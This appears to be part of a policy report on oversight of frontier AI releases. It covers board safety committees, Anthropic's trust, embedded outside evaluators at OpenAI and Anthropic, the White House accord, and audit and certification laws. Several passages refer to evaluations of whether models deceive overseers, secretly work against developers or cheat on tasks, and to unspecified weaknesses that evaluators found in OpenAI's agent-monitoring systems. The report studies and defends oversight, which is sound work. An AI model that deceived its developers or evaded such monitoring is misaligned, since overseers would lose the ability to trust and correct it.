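Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors instead of reviewing individual models, and it holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the board. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock and choose their own successors. Christiano, one of the first trustees, stepped down in 2024 to join the government.

The trustees are more independent of the company than most members of OpenAI's committee, because they do not sit on the company's board. But the trust cannot directly veto a release. Trustees who disliked an imminent decision could complain to the directors or replace the ones they had elected, but that would probably take too long. The directors they elect must also balance safety against investors' returns, and no clause like OpenAI's limits them to considering only the mission.

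Google has relied mainly on internal councils. Its 2025 DeepMind safety frameworks named councils of staff and executives to review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. These people have the expertise and access, but they work for the managers who want to launch. Meta's 2025 framework likewise left release decisions with senior leaders. Both companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes a voluntary pledge on board committees.

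Meta's Oversight Board is more independent than a board committee because none of its members are directors of the company. It makes binding rulings on some decisions about what users can post, which shows that a company can give outsiders real authority over particular decisions. But removing or restoring a post costs Meta far less than delaying a model would, and the Oversight Board usually acts after the company has made its decision.

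US regulators have also required a committee with some protection from management. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook (now Meta) to create an independent privacy committee. Independent directors nominate its members, and removing one takes a supermajority of the board, so Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss a member with his own votes alone. A similar rule would close the gap in OpenAI's agreement on changes to its safety committee's membership.

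### Whether insiders can be independent enough

Critics of these committees worry that members will defer to the company because it chose them and supplies their information, even if they are formally independent. Southern Peru's committee had prominent advisers and no obvious wish to harm the company, but it still could not bring itself to refuse the deal. Even members who join with strong views may become reluctant to use a veto after months of working closely with managers, particularly if they expect to need the managers' cooperation again.

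Defenders can reply that outsiders would usually be too late. A developer may decide within a few hours whether to continue a test, and a regulator might first read about the decision after an accident. Only someone with access to internal results and the authority to give orders can act in that time. Critics who refuse to join cannot halt a release, although they keep their independence.

An invented example shows how much each weakness of a committee matters. Ten dangerous models come before a committee, and managers report the serious problems in six of them. If the committee has its own staff, they find the problems in two of the other four. Members who know about a problem refuse to approve the model half the time in one version of the example, and nine times out of ten in the other.

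| Committee | Dangerous models whose problems it knows about | Expected number it stops |
|---|---|---|
| No staff, often defers | 6 | 3 |
| Own staff, often defers | 8 | 4 |
| No staff, rarely defers | 6 | 5.4 |
| Own staff, rarely defers | 8 | 7.2 |

With these numbers, willing members help more than extra staff, but even the best-staffed and most determined committee misses almost three of the ten. If managers reported only two problems instead of six, extra staff would matter much more, raising the number of models a determined committee stops from fewer than two to more than five.

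Jackson (2026) goes further in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, arguing that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Even an excellent committee would not satisfy that objection, because its authority would still come from inside OpenAI. The committee would still be useful until a public body could make such decisions, and probably afterwards, since a public body could not follow every internal test.

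The defenders' argument about speed is a convincing reason to have a committee, but not a reason for everyone else to defer to its decisions. A committee can stop a test on Friday and explain the decision to a reviewer the next week. Christiano's position is close to this. He joined because he thought he could help from inside, and he wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

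### What would earn deference

A committee would have a much better claim to deference if most of its members had no seat on the company's board, no stock in the company and no significant business with it. They should serve fixed terms that managers cannot cut short. One or two former employees would be acceptable, and their expertise might be necessary, if they disclosed their ties and the other members could outvote them.

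The committee's mandate should include whether to release a model at all, and members should consider this before the company announces a date. They also need their own technical staff and a way for employees to report problems to them directly. The company should report serious incidents to the committee and senior management at the same time, because a summary written a week later may leave out the most important doubts.

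Finally, the members should write down their reasons for each decision. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general in 2025 to require such records, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. The members should also record which evidence would have led to the opposite decision, so that a reviewer could check whether they applied the same standard the next time. Publishing the number and length of the delays the committee ordered would reveal few trade secrets.

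If a committee had all of these features, a reviewer could reasonably accept most of its decisions after checking that it was honest, informed and willing to refuse. For the most dangerous models, the reviewer should still examine the committee's reasoning, as judges can under *Zapata*. OpenAI's committee has the required authority and a chair outside the company's board, and it has formally requested delays at least twice. But it has no known staff, its membership overlaps with the company's board, and its contract is unpublished, so its approval should count as evidence that a release is reasonable without creating a presumption that it is.

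## Outside evaluators and audit laws as a remedy

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but it has no known staff of its own to look for reasons to do so. Outside evaluators could help. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by the AI policy research group GovAI, outsiders have mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, although many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted a few embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to unreleased models, internal records or staff.

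An evaluator who finds a serious problem may still be unable to do much about it. A developer can disagree with an outside assessment and go ahead, unless it also needs the evaluator's sign-off. Suppose an evaluator tells the company with the Friday deadline that its repaired filter still doesn't work. After an assessment, the company can launch anyway and defend its decision later, but if it needed a sign-off, it would have to fix the filter, change the evaluator's mind or let the rival launch first.

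### What a report can change

Developers have worked with outside assessors for several years without giving them a veto. OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says these tests "supplement" the ones it runs under its own Preparedness Framework, so the company still decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold.

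Reports can still influence a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. METR had apparently persuaded Anthropic to change its published safety argument.

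But the review appeared about three months after the date of the report. An assessment that late can't affect the decision it examines, though it can improve the developer's next one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

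1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
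4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This structure covers decisions about safeguards better than decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A filter is a control, so checking whether it works is close to checking whether it is good enough. But when the question is whether a model gives an amateur meaningful help with a weapon, the auditor might confirm that the company monitors its models' capabilities without ever forming an opinion on a borderline result.

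The outside auditor only reports its findings, and any power to hold back a model would belong to the board committee. A determined committee could delay a release over an unfixed problem, but the report might change nothing if the committee usually defers to managers.

The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the accord's main legal effect may be indirect. A company that publicly says it follows the accord but doesn't could face the kind of claim California has made about OpenAI's statements on testing.

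### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to try out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the researchers could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

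The two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring and restricting its own AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence about commercial pressure, because OpenAI had reasons of its own to fix flaws in a system that protects its computers.

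OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed, although they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. An evaluator can read that material and give the public its conclusions and whatever evidence it can share. Anthropic also said that evaluators should understand how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

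Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

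METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Those weapons are the subject closest to the Friday decision. If SecureBio concluded that Anthropic had underestimated the danger, Anthropic could stop it from publishing that conclusion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

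Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings.

OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It had signed agreements with four organisations:

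- Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
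- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any evaluator's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

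Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because one of the models behind the July attack had not been released. Under these terms, Transluce could report a flaw in an older product but not the same flaw in a more capable internal model.

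The following table compares the three programmes.

| Point | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | METR at Anthropic (from October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (from November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
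| Size | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Access | Internal code and documents, with an escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, tests and records, which differ by assessor |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
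| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redactions whose effect they can explain |
| Power over release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

All three are therefore assessment programmes. The nearest thing to a sign-off is Transluce's link to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve them. This would give the committee evidence that has not passed through the company's managers. The committee could then halt a release based on Transluce's findings, but Transluce's terms do not require it to.

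### The minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a standard for such programmes on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked for at least the following:

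1. Evaluators are independent. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. Any redaction process has a time limit and protects only important interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
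4. Developers cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, so some of those setting the standard belong to organisations that would benefit from better access. But the ban on other significant business with developers would cost evaluators money, which makes the standard look less self-serving.

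METR and Transluce do well on independence from fees. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply access and computing. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor still has a reason to please a client that might make another offer.

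Anthropic's list of evaluators includes Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Before relying on Faculty's conclusions, a reviewer would want to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

OpenAI can make a stronger case for the variety of its evaluators, because four organisations are working on different problems. Anthropic has given only METR deep access so far, though it is talking to others. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, Anthropic's other evaluators may have too little access to notice it.

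Anthropic comes closer to meeting the conditions on access and publication. METR's access there falls slightly short of an employee's, since a senior researcher could presumably look at a model's architecture. That could matter when the architecture affects safety, for example by making a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Transluce says its access at OpenAI "is not comparable" to an employee's.

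Neither company's published terms go far enough to protect evaluators from retaliation. An organisation that takes no fees can still lose its invitation. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, and it will be negotiating the terms at about the time it writes its first report. Its staff may ignore this completely, but if researchers found such an arrangement between an accountant and a client, they would study it as a possible source of bias.

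The five are conditions for believing an evaluator's assessment. They do not give the evaluator any power over a release, which a sign-off would need. An evaluator could satisfy all five and publish a damning report, and the developer could still launch the model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's access

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive. Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

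Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he knows the subject well because he was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack.

Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI can often approve evaluators' staff and can choose whom the evaluators speak to. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its tone warrants caution, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

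OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It said nothing to ITPro about Altman's pledge, but the blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the programme as supporting OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord.

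OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for these limits. An evaluator who has read its training code could later work for a rival, and Transluce's terms describe staff approval as a way to screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He still concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, and Transluce's own description of its access strongly supports that conclusion.

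The limits on publishing what employees say matter most for evidence of commercial pressure. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her manager had cancelled a week of tests because of a rival's launch, Apollo could look for a record of the cancellation, but the reason might exist only in a conversation or a Slack message. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn that the missing information concerned a rival's launch.

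The rule does protect against unfair damage from published rumours, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. A better rule would let the evaluator publish an account that two employees gave separately, labelled as unconfirmed and alongside OpenAI's response.

METR's position at Anthropic looks better suited to finding out why the company made a decision, because Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But employees who own stock may hesitate to tell an outsider something that could delay a launch, even with their managers' permission.

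### Time and people

Full access is useful only if evaluators have time to use it. According to Mother Jones, METR and Redwood's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack began with two days on site and ended with six. The three investigators had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

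The investigators deserve credit for admitting this, but it shows how far an evaluator's resources can fall behind a developer's. If 1,200 agents each produced 50 pages of records, a person reading 500 pages a day would need 120 days to read them all.

Earlier in the year, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote the GovAI paper, warned that evaluators often receive limited access, information and time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Neither the six-week pilot nor the four-month one is continuous, although each could lead to something longer.

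A deadline can also affect when the public hears the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the company had 30 days to respond and planned to launch in 14, customers would be using the model for more than two weeks before they could read the report. The evaluator could still announce before the launch that it had found a serious problem, without describing it.

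### Where the law gives outside review weight

Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028 under SB 315. These audits are a stronger guarantee than a voluntary programme because a developer cannot cancel them after an embarrassing report.

Outside audits will happen less often than reviews by a permanent team could. A developer that releases a new model every three months might already be selling four of them by the time the auditor reports. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors filed many false reports.

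Illinois's approach would be most useful for checking whether the company did what it had promised. It could catch a developer that skipped a test or lowered a threshold without announcing it. Those are serious failures, and outsiders currently have few ways to discover them.

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the most advanced models should use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They do not need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, or if they searched in good time and could not find anyone qualified. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether six weeks with selected models is enough.

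Article 55 of the EU's AI Act lets developers of the riskiest general-purpose models rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that meets such a standard is presumed to have obeyed the law on the duties the standard covers, but signing the Code creates no such presumption. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

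The difference resembles the one between evidence and deference in Delaware. A developer that relies on the Code can offer its outside evaluation as evidence, but officials can still find it unconvincing. Under a presumption of conformity, officials would assume the developer had complied unless they had reason to think otherwise. If a future standard accepted an evaluator the developer had picked and briefed, the presumption would protect the same weak arrangements that critics object to now.

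Under the AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models and can require developers to restrict or withdraw them. This is close to a power of refusal, although developers do not need permission before they launch. It separates the evaluators from the company that profits and gives a public body the final decision.

California lawmakers have considered two other ways to give private reviewers a legal role. Under an early draft of SB 813, private organisations approved by the state would certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone injured by its model sued. This would have given developers a reason to accept outside review voluntarily, but it could also have weakened their reasons to be careful.

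Suppose an accident would cause $40 billion of damage, and a court would make the developer pay for all of it. Delaying release by a month costs the developer $30 million and lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. Without a certificate, the delay saves $40 million in expected damages, so the developer waits. If the certificate would defeat a lawsuit with probability *q*, the delay saves only (1 − *q*) × $40 million, so releasing immediately is cheaper when *q* is above 25%.

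The certificate would do no harm in this example if the certifier required the extra month. The public would then get the delay without relying on a lawsuit after the accident. A lenient certifier would be dangerous because the developer would face neither a demanding review beforehand nor full liability afterwards. If certifiers competed for developers' business, the lenient ones would probably attract more of it.

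A certificate that carried no special legal protection would be safer. In a negligence case, the developer could still offer it as evidence of reasonable care. The injured person could respond that the certifier had seen only part of the evidence, and the court could decide how much weight to give the certificate.

The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, focused on AI auditors. They would register with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about their conduct. A public register might help buyers and courts notice an auditor that approved almost everything. But registration alone would not give an honest auditor access to a reluctant developer's records, or any power to act if the developer ignored its conclusions.

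### What a sign-off would need

A developer could reasonably ask for deference if an outside body with no stake in the launch had approved it. But approval based on a weak review could be worse than none, since it would protect a bad decision from further scrutiny.

The evaluator and the developer should set the scope of the review before anyone knows the results. *MFW* imposes a similar rule on controlling stockholders, who must promise both protections before bargaining begins. For the Friday decision, the two sides might agree in March that the filter fails if skilled testers get past it within ten working days. If testers get past it in four days in June, the company cannot argue that four days is long enough. The evaluator should be free to add tests if it finds something unexpected, but neither side should be able to drop a test already agreed on.

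Someone other than the developer should appoint the evaluator. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of approving an inadequate filter. A developer that consults three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval. A regulator could prevent this by assigning an evaluator at random from a qualified list, or by requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it starts.

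Evaluators' funding should not depend on their findings or on being invited back. Nonprofits that refuse fees have removed one source of pressure, but they may struggle to review every major release at several companies. A levy on developers could pay for more reviews. Axios reported annual revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, so a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $70 million a year. A public body could distribute the money for fixed terms, so that an evaluator who rejected a model would keep its funding for the rest of the term.

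METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best existing model for access and publication, but a reviewer with the power to approve releases would need somewhat more access. Such a reviewer should be able to see a model's architecture when it affects the safety case, read messages about the decision under review, and interview any employee in private. The developer could still redact customers' data and trade secrets from the published review. An independent referee, perhaps at a regulator, should settle disputes about redactions, because readers can't judge a redaction without seeing the missing text.

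The power to block a release is the hardest part to design. If evaluators held it, employees might become less candid with them, and developers would have a much stronger reason to influence who was appointed. These are good reasons to have the evaluator publish its finding and a public authority decide, within a fixed period such as 30 days, whether the release can go ahead. The authority should also consider what users would lose by waiting, which a safety evaluator has little reason to estimate.

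Such a system would not suit every decision. A developer's own committee can stop a dangerous test more quickly than an outside evaluator can. A small update to a model already on sale should not need the same review as a new model with greater abilities in biology. Legislators could limit compulsory sign-off to models whose worst plausible accident would cost far more than the developer could pay.
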